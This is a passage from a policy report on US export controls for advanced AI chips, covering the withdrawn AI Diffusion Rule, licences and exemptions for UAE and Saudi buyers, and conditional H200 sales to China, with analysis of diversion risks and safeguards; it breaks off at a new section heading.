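National validated status would have suited the company better. The limit rose above 1,187 million TPP in the third quarter of 2025, and the chips would not have counted towards Poland's cap. The company would have had to meet the security standards and give BIS a list of its customers. It would probably have needed its government's help too, although the rule was inconsistent. Under one passage, the United States "may" seek assurances from the government first, while another made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility.

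The company could instead have rented computing power from an American competitor. The American cloud company with a million H100s could have placed 70,000 of them in Poland, more than the ordinary cap for the entire country. The rule thus favoured the largest American companies over local ones, unless the local companies could qualify for validated status.

### Arguments for and against the rule

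BIS wanted to give industry predictability, and companies could learn more from a published three-year schedule than from separate licence decisions. But BIS set limits only through 2027 and planned to review them every year. It also generally limited licences for these chips to one year instead of the usual four. A company deciding whether to build a data centre that would run for a decade would still have faced considerable uncertainty.

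A stronger argument is that a cap limits the losses when other checks fail. Company-1's alleged purchases came to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the cap for a middle-group country. Company-1 was based in Southeast Asia, where no country was in the group of allies, so it would have needed either validated status or licences. BIS would have had to refuse most of the licences even if it had believed the false records. With validated status, Company-1 could have bought more, but only after a review of its data centres.

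The rule also gave buyers a reason to improve their security, since doing so could increase their supply several times over. Anthropic, an American AI developer, supported the rule in April 2025 but wanted a lower limit on orders that needed no licence. CSIS did not assess the tiers, but in an article on a separate proposal for tracking chips it recommended a related approach, with simpler access for companies that agree to voluntary verification and punitive measures for those that persistently break the rules.

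Ranking countries caused the most obvious diplomatic problem. The European Commission objected as soon as BIS announced the rule, because it restricted access for some member states and not others. A German company could buy chips for a site in Germany by signing a certificate, but needed a licence or validated status to put the same chips in Poland. Close military partners of the United States had good reason to question their placement in the middle group.

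American companies objected too. Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken US competitiveness. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that the government should keep the security standards but drop the caps, because middle-group countries would otherwise turn to China for AI infrastructure. Dropping the caps would have removed the main diplomatic grievance, but also the only part of the scheme that limits the damage when a buyer deceives the inspectors.

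The warning about Chinese suppliers probably mattered more for later years than for 2025. Huawei had recently lost its supply of TSMC dies and would have had trouble filling large foreign orders. But the rule could have encouraged customers to start looking for alternatives before any were ready. Validated end users also had to end their dependence on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, which would have forced some companies to choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

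The paperwork was heavy and not always well coordinated. One part of the rule required validated data centres to report their inventory by 15 January and 15 July, while another required a detailed count of chips by 1 February and 1 August. BIS expected the rule to produce about 800 more submissions, and by its standard estimates each would take from under a minute to an hour and a half. These estimates do not appear to include bringing a data centre up to the security standards, which would have been the main cost for most applicants.

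### Withdrawal and what remains

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. That month, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime. Morrison Foerster later wrote that the decision came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The Trump administration then turned to deals with individual governments.

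The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, an August 2026 copy of the regulations, contained the security standards for validated end users. Data centres therefore faced the same uncertainty as foundries about which requirements still applied.

BIS ended the worldwide licence requirement on 19 November 2026, which removed the basis for the country caps. It also removed the control on model weights and several of the licence exceptions. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept an exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. The exception lets private companies outside the barred group receive chips to develop, produce or store them, as long as the finished products go to customers outside that group. It is more useful now that sales to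 Malaysia and four other countries need a licence, because it should let factories there keep assembling and testing servers.

The data centre programme of 2024 probably survives in some form, because it came from a separate rule and withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule would not by itself abolish it. But the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced much of the programme's text, and it is unclear whether BIS has restored the original version. This matters to applicants because the original required data centres to report what each customer was using computing power for, but had no fixed schedule of limits on that power. The January 2025 version set limits and dropped the reports.

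## Licences for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In May 2025, the week BIS said it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, President Donald Trump toured the Gulf and announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). American officials now negotiated with each government and approved buyers by name instead of setting country caps. The main buyers are G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

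### Why Gulf sales needed licences

Both countries were in Country Group D:4, so sales of advanced AI chips there had needed licences since 2023. BIS's stated policy was a presumption of approval, but G42's links to China made officials cautious. The company had used Huawei equipment, and its investment arm had owned shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. In January 2024 the House Select Committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42. The following month, G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments.

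American officials also worried about resale. CSIS names the UAE, a busy trading hub, as a key place for diversion, along with Malaysia and Hong Kong. Even if the chips stayed in Abu Dhabi, G42 could rent them to Chinese companies. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, reports that this possibility was partly why licences for companies like G42 were contentious.

### Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42

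Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances in a binding agreement. They did not publish the text, but press reports at the time said G42 had promised to remove Huawei equipment and check who its customers were. Smith told Reuters Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises.

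Removing Chinese equipment makes it harder for suppliers to spy on a data centre through hardware they supplied, but it does not stop G42 from reselling chips or renting them out, so the customer checks mattered too.

The agreement relied on Microsoft to help police its partner G42. With a board seat and a large technical contract, Microsoft would learn much more about a data centre than an official who visits once a year. It also has a reason to overlook problems, because reporting G42 could damage its $1.5 billion investment. But Microsoft needs export licences for data centres in many countries, so it would risk far more than that investment by concealing a serious violation.

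### The 2025 agreements and approvals

Under the May 2025 framework, the UAE planned an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of electricity. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a one-gigawatt data centre as part of that plan. The UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones. Freifeld reports that the preliminary agreement allowed for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington.

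Actual approvals were smaller:

| Approval | Recipient | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Licences under President Joe Biden | Microsoft, for the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s |
| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
| November 2025 | Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |

Microsoft published its figures in November 2025. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992, a little under a third of the H100's, so Microsoft's licences cover about 26,000 H100-equivalents. G42 and Humain could each buy about 88,000 H100-equivalents if a GB300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the ratio that Epoch AI's figures imply for the similar B200.

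That is well above the 49,900 H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed all ordinary licence holders in either country through 2027. A company with validated status could have had 120,000 by early 2026.

The approvals were modest by the industry's standards. Reuters, in a report carried by the American radio station KFGO, valued 35,000 chips at about $1 billion. Company-1, the buyer in the Supermicro indictment, allegedly spent two and a half times as much. On the day of the approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as it had permission for.

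### Published and unpublished conditions

The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gives the quantities and one general condition, that both companies meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but doesn't list those requirements. It adds that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that officials were still working out details when they announced the approvals.

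The statement therefore leaves open whether G42 and Humain may rent chips to Chinese companies, how often they must count their equipment and whether American inspectors may visit unannounced. It also specifies no penalty for a breach beyond those in ordinary export law. BIS promised to monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis" but did not explain how.

BIS could publish the reporting schedule and the limits on customers for the Gulf while keeping detailed descriptions of guards and alarms secret, since those would help a thief. In January 2025 it published detailed security standards for validated end users without identifying the weak points of any building. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) supports Gulf exports but also suggests publicising the requirements. This would help other companies in the region, which currently cannot tell what they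 would have to build to get the same approval.

### The UAE's exemption of July 2026

Eight months later, BIS stopped requiring licences for the UAE's most important buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country out of D:4 and into A:5, a group made up mostly of American allies. That would normally have ended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted buyers by name:

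| Buyer in the UAE | Treatment under the July 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Licence, with a promise of favourable review |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence, unless BIS adds them to the list |

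Approving buyers individually made sense because the UAE, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), belongs to none of the four international arrangements through which most of this group coordinates export controls. Freifeld reports that it is the only country in the group outside all four.

The rule sets no quantity limit, building security standard or reporting schedule for listed buyers. The main condition is that the final recipient and all end users in the UAE are on the list, though intermediate distributors do not have to be.

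Suppose a distributor tells a server maker that G42 has ordered 2,000 servers. Before July, the server maker would have needed a licence, and officials could have compared the order with G42's allowance. Now the server maker has to check for itself that the order is real. BIS included a column of addresses in the list to help with this, but marked the entries for G42 and Core42 "reserved". A server maker that only checked the list would not catch a smuggler who used G42's name and a warehouse in Dubai, but one that telephoned G42 would.

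The exemption also removes a source of information for BIS. Servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi do not pass through American customs, so a licence file may have been the government's best record of them. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities, but the rule does not set a number of inspections.

Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that, despite the exemption, a sale needs a licence if the recipient has a Chinese parent company, or if the seller knows that the chips will train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. When BIS published the rule, critics feared that G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing, according to Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026). BIS narrowed that gap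 in November 2026 with its worldwide licence requirement for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The UAE exemption does not override the part of the EAR that contains this requirement, so it should apply to G42 as well.

Other companies in the UAE can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives no role to the Defense and Energy departments, which helped review validated end users. The short deadline would help, for example, a Dubai hospital group that wants its own servers, but it leaves little time to trace an applicant's ownership when it is complicated.

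BIS expects the whole rule to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year, saving 25 hours of paperwork and $950. A company with a half-built data centre benefits more from no longer having to wait for a decision before ordering.

### G42's deadline to become American

G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to become "U.S. companies", or they will have to apply again to stay on the list. The rule does not specify what a company must do to qualify. Qualifying could mean moving its headquarters, registering in the United States or selling a majority of its shares to Americans.

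G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). A minority sale would leave the current owners in control but could bring in directors with a legal duty to ask questions, especially if an American company bought a large stake.

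If G42 became an American company, US courts and regulators could reach it more easily, but the servers would be no harder to move. Supermicro is an American company, and prosecutors allege that one of its co-founders helped to divert its servers. The condition would also be a major concession for the UAE, because its leading AI company would have to give up some of its national character to keep buying chips. India rejected a lesser condition in the 1980s, when it refused to let Americans operate a single Cray supercomputer.

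### Saudi Arabia's chips in 2026

Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment, so Humain still needs licences. By August 2026, servers with AMD's MI355X chips were serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond" (TradeArabia, 2026, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*), so Humain is already renting computing power across borders. Amazon's Saudi cloud project was also due to launch in 2026 (Combs, 2026, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*).

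In October Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of additional Nvidia capacity, or about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the first deployments were planned for the last quarter of 2026, with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems to follow in 2027. Of the 84 megawatts, 50 are for an American customer that Humain did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the chips are spread evenly across the 84 megawatts, that customer would get about 16,000.

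These announcements show that the Saudi programme is growing, but they are poor evidence of compliance. They do not show how many chips Humain has received under its November 2025 approval or whether American officials have counted them.

### Would the safeguards stop diversion?

The Gulf agreements rely on several safeguards, including operation by American cloud companies, restricted access to buildings and Gulf investment in the United States. These safeguards differ in how well they protect against smuggling, remote use by Chinese companies and the theft of model weights.

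Having an American cloud company operate the servers is a good safeguard against physical smuggling. Microsoft, for example, makes money by keeping its servers running, so it would lose revenue if a rack went missing and would soon notice. Unlike a trader, it also buys equipment to use rather than resell. The protection is weaker before the servers reach the data centre, while freight companies and contractors have them.

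Having American companies operate the chips also helps prevent unauthorised remote use. Tang and Tran note that cloud companies already measure each customer's use for billing and can cut off access. But they also cite reports that Chinese-linked customers have hidden their identities behind intermediaries. An American cloud company can refuse customers it recognises as Chinese, but it may still accept a new company in Dubai that is secretly working for a Chinese customer.

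The large American cloud companies' main advantage in protecting model weights is their long experience defending valuable data against foreign governments. But they are also likely to bring the most valuable models. A G42 data centre running only ordinary business software would hold much less worth stealing than one running an American company's frontier model.

Restricted access means separating the AI servers from the rest of a data centre and controlling who can enter. Smith described one version to Reuters in 2024 as a "vault within a vault". Guards and entry logs offer less protection against smuggling if the owner is involved, because the owner usually employs the guards and keeps the logs.

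Electricity use provides a separate check. Humain's figures imply about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, so 35,000 such chips would need about 109 megawatts at full use. If a site reported that many chips at full use but drew only 60 megawatts, an inspector would have good reason to count them. The test is rough because idle chips use less power. However, the power company may own the meter.

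To limit remote use, the licence has to cover customers as well as physical access. Specialists whom Tang and Tran consulted thought this "quite doable" for data centres abroad, because the United States can make screened users, approved locations and audits a condition of the export. Physical separation is more useful for protecting model weights, since someone with physical access to a server may be able to copy data from it directly. A thief could also break in over the network, so the servers need strong cyber security as well.

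The UAE's promise to match its data centres with investment in the United States is mainly a way to keep AI computing from moving abroad, and it does not directly prevent chip diversion. In theory, it also gives the UAE more to lose if Washington discovers a violation. But Emirati direct investment in the United States is already worth over $1 trillion, according to the Federal Register. If the UAE would tolerate smuggling with that much at stake, a few more data centres are unlikely to deter it.

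### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration wants to make similar deals in other countries. In July 2025 the president signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, which promotes complete packages of American technology. A group of companies can propose a package containing chips, servers, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. The government can then support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

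The order requires each proposal to cover the security of its AI models and systems, explain who would build, own and operate the data centres, and comply with existing export controls. But it sets no common standard for guards, customer checks or inspections, and it does not exempt packages from licensing, so BIS must set the security terms for any chips.

Selling a complete package could still reduce diversion. A foreign buyer that depends on an American cloud company for software and maintenance has more to lose by sending its servers to China. The effect is smaller if American companies only supply equipment and a local company runs the site. The programme permits either arrangement, so its effect on security will depend on each contract.

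### Arguments over the Gulf deals

Supporters of the licences see the Gulf as a source of money, energy and computing power for the United States in its competition with China. The Middle East Institute calls that competition a "compute marathon" and argues that the United States must build AI infrastructure with foreign partners to surpass China in scale. This argument is persuasive where American companies or their allies use the chips, but less so where the users are kept secret, because computing power in Abu Dhabi adds to China's total if a Chinese company rents it.

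BIS also points to the UAE's close military ties with Washington and its improved export controls. The July rule credits the country with a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the chip access as recognition of that support. Rewarding an ally this way complicates enforcement, because officials who grant chip access in return for military help may hesitate to withdraw it over a late inventory or a refused inspection.

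The exemption also reduces BIS's leverage. While G42 needed licences, BIS could hold up the next shipment until the company corrected a problem. Now BIS would have to remove G42 from a public list, which would offend a defence partner. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new arrangement leaves no room for debate within the administration. The April 2027 deadline restores some of BIS's bargaining power over G42, but the exemption for the Emirati government has no expiry date.

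Senator Elizabeth Warren sees a conflict of interest. She said in July 2026 that the UAE royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had also used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Warren called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule.

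These transactions do not prove that the Trump family's interests influenced the decision, and the administration had military and commercial reasons for it. But the rule contains no assessment of how well G42 kept its promises to remove Chinese equipment, screen customers and protect its chips. Publishing one would help the administration answer Warren, and BIS will need one anyway if G42 has to reapply in April 2027.

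## Conditional sales of the H20 and H200 to China

In 2025 the Trump administration also began approving sales to China itself, the main target of the controls. It first allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, in return for a share of the proceeds. It then allowed sales of the much stronger H200, in return for a larger share and subject to a list of security conditions.

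### From the H20 to the H200

The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 by Nvidia's published figures, just under one of the 3A090.b thresholds, but it has fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. According to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, the administration banned H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July, but held back the licences. In August Huang and Trump agreed that the US government would receive 15 per cent of the proceeds. Trump called it "a little deal" and said the opening request had been for 20 per cent, according to *Trump’s unprecedented, potentially unconstitutional deal with Nvidia and AMD, explained* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

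In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent share of the revenue. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip that Chinese companies could lawfully buy. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

Members of Congress had already objected to the H20 deal in a September 2025 letter (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025). They complained that a cabinet official had admitted using the licences as leverage in trade talks, and argued that this undermined the credibility of export controls. It could also make enforcement harder abroad, since Malaysia and Singapore have less reason to use police time keeping a chip out of China if the US may soon allow its sale there.

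### What the January 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory.

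According to the manufacturers' figures, the H200 has a TPP of about 15,830, the same as the H100, and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X falls just under both ceilings, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s, so BIS probably set them with that chip in mind. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both ceilings.

To get case-by-case review, the seller must certify that the sale meets these conditions:

| Condition | What it is meant to prevent | Who can check it after delivery |
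|---|---|---|
| Exports of the product to China and Macau are at most 50 per cent of US shipments | China building up more of a chip than American users have | BIS, from the seller's records |
| The sale delays no American orders and takes no foundry capacity from American customers | Chinese demand crowding out American buyers | American customers can report delays, but lost foundry capacity is hard to trace |
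| No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no blacklisted parties | Direct help to China's armed forces | The buyer, or American officials if China cooperates |
| The buyer screens its customers | Banned users renting the chips | The buyer |
| The seller lists intended remote users from China and seven other places | Hidden customers | BIS can check the names, but only the buyer knows who logs in |
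| A buyer that rents out computing power restricts access to models trained on the chips | A banned user obtaining the model instead of the chips | Mostly the buyer |
| The seller describes the site's physical security | Theft or removal of the chips | Anyone allowed to visit |
| An independent US laboratory tests a sample from every shipment | A stronger chip leaving under a weaker one's name | The laboratory, but only before export |

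BIS can check the volume limit without leaving the United States. The limit compares total TPP, but because it applies to one product at a time, it works like a count of chips:

exports to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × shipments to US customers since the chip's launch

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that this limit would allow just under a million H200s, which implies that US customers had received just under two million. The limit is based on past shipments, so it does not fall as American data centres retire their H200s. But it does prevent Nvidia from using this route for another chip designed only for China, because a chip with no US sales would have a limit of zero.

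The customer and security conditions are much harder to verify, because most of the information comes from the Chinese buyer. BIS promises to confirm relevant parts of it "routinely", by methods it considers appropriate, but the rule sets no schedule for inspections, inventories or updated customer lists. Under the 2024 rules, even validated data centres, which were in friendlier countries, had to send regular inventories. Individual licences for China may include a similar duty, but the rule does not require it.

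Suppose Tencent, a Chinese internet company with a large cloud business, gets a licence. The seller gives BIS a list of the customers Tencent expects to serve with the chips. A month later a new customer signs up, using a shell company to hide its links to a military laboratory. Tencent still has a duty to keep this customer out, but it may not detect those links, and BIS has no independent record of who uses the servers.

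The limits on trained models are also hard to apply. A cloud company needs permission from BIS to transfer the weights to anyone not named in the licence, and it may not give a banned user even indirect remote access to the model. Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. Read literally, the rule would stop a cloud company from publishing the weights of any model it trained on licensed H200s. A violation would be easy to spot if the company announced which chips it had used, but it has little reason to do so.

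BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. Tencent, for example, would probably be refused H200s for a data centre in Singapore, but can get case-by-case review for the same chips in Shenzhen, where American officials have little access. The presumption also applies to transfers within China, so a licensed buyer cannot simply sell its chips to another Chinese company.

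### The 25 per cent tariff and its legality

The new policy covers only exports from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China must first go to the United States for testing. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of such chips, with exemptions for American data centres, research, start-ups and many other domestic uses. Chips that enter only for testing on their way to China are not exempt, so the government collects its share through the tariff.

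The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale. Its review could catch a mislabelled chip, but the H200 was already well known, so the security benefit is probably small. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) quotes media reporting that it is "widely accepted" that the review exists to let the government collect the money.

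This arrangement may break the law in several ways. The Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS from charging a fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. Dong (2026) argues in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the government has merely moved collection of the fee from the licensing stage to customs. Defenders could answer that the tariff might also apply to some chips for domestic use, and would not apply to chips made in the United States and sold to China. The Congressional Research Service found no court decisions interpreting the ban on fees.

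Trump based the tariff on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court has accepted that this power includes duties. But Trump's stated concern was American dependence on foreign chips, and the tariff exempts nearly all the chips that Americans use. It falls mainly on chips that enter the country because BIS requires it.

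The constitution also prohibits taxes on exports. Dong considers this argument stronger for the H200 than for the H20, because the H20 could go straight from Taiwan to China, while the H200 has to pass through the United States. That route makes the charge look like an import tariff, but it also makes the chips American exports. The Supreme Court allows fees that pay for a government service, but such a fee should reflect the service. A charge of 25 per cent of a chip's value has no clear connection to the cost of reviewing a licence.

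Nvidia has little reason to sue, since the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences. Dong suggests other plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, American buyers whose orders arrive late and states that lose tax revenue. The Congressional Research Service is less certain that anyone has the legal right to bring such a case. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, but to obtain company records rather than to overturn the arrangement (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*).

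Whatever the courts decide, the tariff gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. At an illustrative import value of $25,000 a chip, the government would collect $6,250 on each, so fewer than 9,000 chips would bring in as much as BIS's 2025 enforcement budget of $55 million. The January rule does not reserve any of that money for checking where the chips go.

### Many approvals, few deliveries

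The licences led to almost no sales at first. In February 2026, a Commerce Department enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had yet to sell any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told lawmakers that the quantity of H200s delivered to mainland China and Hong Kong was "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

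BIS had been approving sales on a much larger scale. On 19 November Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish confidential licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about 26 per cent of that total. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

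The committee highlighted four buyers. *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, lists allocations of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr reports that the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after they got their licences.

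That list is not part of the January rule, which uses the definitions of military users and the blacklists in the EAR. BIS can therefore lawfully approve sales to Tencent even though another department considers the company tied to the Chinese military. But excluding military use achieves little if BIS judges a large technology company by its commercial business alone.

The committee also said that Nvidia had proposed to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with some sales. This allegation raises doubts about how carefully Nvidia checked its intermediaries, but it concerns applications and does not show that BIS approved those companies or that they diverted anything. There are also questions about the government's checks. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler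 pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

### China's import limits and the stock in Hong Kong

Chinese officials had their own security objections. In the summer of 2025 they summoned Nvidia over "backdoor" risks in the H20, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to reach or control the chip, according to a CTV News report linked in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*. Nvidia denied that its chips contain any. Beijing has a commercial reason to raise such fears, because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. Even so, the American conditions add to the suspicion, because the chips now pass through an American laboratory and the buyer has to help give Washington a list of its customers.

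Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio, and warned companies against foreign chips unless they were strictly necessary. In July 2026, The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, less than a quarter of what BIS had approved. It wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference (running finished models).

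In November Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). One source said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Even if all ten companies that Reuters had reported as approved got that many, the total would be 100,000.

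If both Kessler and Reuters were right, nearly all of the Hong Kong stock arrived after mid-July. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips needed licences. It is not clear whether the chips were licensed or which companies own them. If they were all licensed, they make up about two-thirds of the chips that BIS approved up to May.

### Do legal sales replace smuggling?

A Chinese company that can buy an H200 from Nvidia, with a warranty and technical support, has less reason to pay a smuggler. The brisk smuggling reported after the H20 ban in 2025 partly supports this argument. But many buyers would have wanted something better than an H20 anyway, so the ban may explain only part of the smuggling.

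Prices in 2026 do not suggest that legal sales have replaced the unofficial market. One Reuters source said sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan a chip, including its share of the rest of the server. These prices are not a fair test of the argument, though, because Beijing has kept most of the legal supply out of the market. Growing demand for AI could also have raised the price.

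Beijing's limits may have created a new reason to smuggle. Hong Kong holds a large stock of a chip that sells for very high prices just across the border. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had already moved through intermediaries and indirect routes. If a chip reaches anyone other than the buyer named on its licence, the transfer probably counts as diversion under US rules as well, even though Washington approved the original sale.

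Legal H200s are also a poor substitute for Blackwell chips, which Epoch AI assumes are a large part of the smuggling trade. Reuters' source put the price of a Blackwell server in China at more than 20 million yuan, over three times that of an H200 server. A company willing to pay that much is unlikely to settle for a licensed H200.

### Dependence and computing power

Supporters of the sales also hope to keep Chinese developers using American technology. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that H200 sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Nvidia told Axios that critics were unintentionally helping foreign competitors on American blacklists (*Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips*, 2026). The argument has some force because a laboratory that has written its programs for Nvidia's chips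 cannot easily switch to Huawei's.

Beijing is rationing the chips to avoid becoming dependent on them. Tang and Tran expect H200 imports to serve as a temporary bridge while Chinese production grows. Reserving inference for domestic chips gives Huawei and its Chinese rivals a protected market, while H200s are used for training, which domestic chips handle less well. Even David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a headline in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

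The best evidence that Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia is their demand for a weaker product, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, which complies with the export rules. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of these cards, at list prices totalling over $35 billion. Nvidia can apparently keep many of its Chinese customers without selling them H200s.

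Opponents argue that the sales add to China's computing power without slowing its chipmaking. Just under a million H200s would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026, according to an estimate Tang and Tran cite. If each of the 879,868 approved chips provides at least as much computing power as an H100, they would equal about half of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimated China had at the end of 2025. They would also exceed Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips ever smuggled into the country.

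Extra chips would be valuable to Chinese developers because they are short of computing power. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that new American limits on renting chips abroad could delay some Chinese models. The claim that H200 sales would leave Chinese chipmaking unaffected is harder to support. Unlimited imports could take customers from Huawei, which is presumably one reason Beijing does not allow them.

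The evidence so far favours opponents of the sales on the question of dependence, but the chips have added much less computing power than the approvals suggest, mainly because of Beijing's import policy. If the chips in Hong Kong already have licences for mainland buyers and Beijing admits them, the January rule lets those buyers start using them without further review by BIS.

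## Malaysia, Singapore and the five-country licence of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company. None of the five is under a US arms embargo, and all trade heavily with American companies. BIS added them because it thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to be diverted to China.

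### How trading hubs became the main concern

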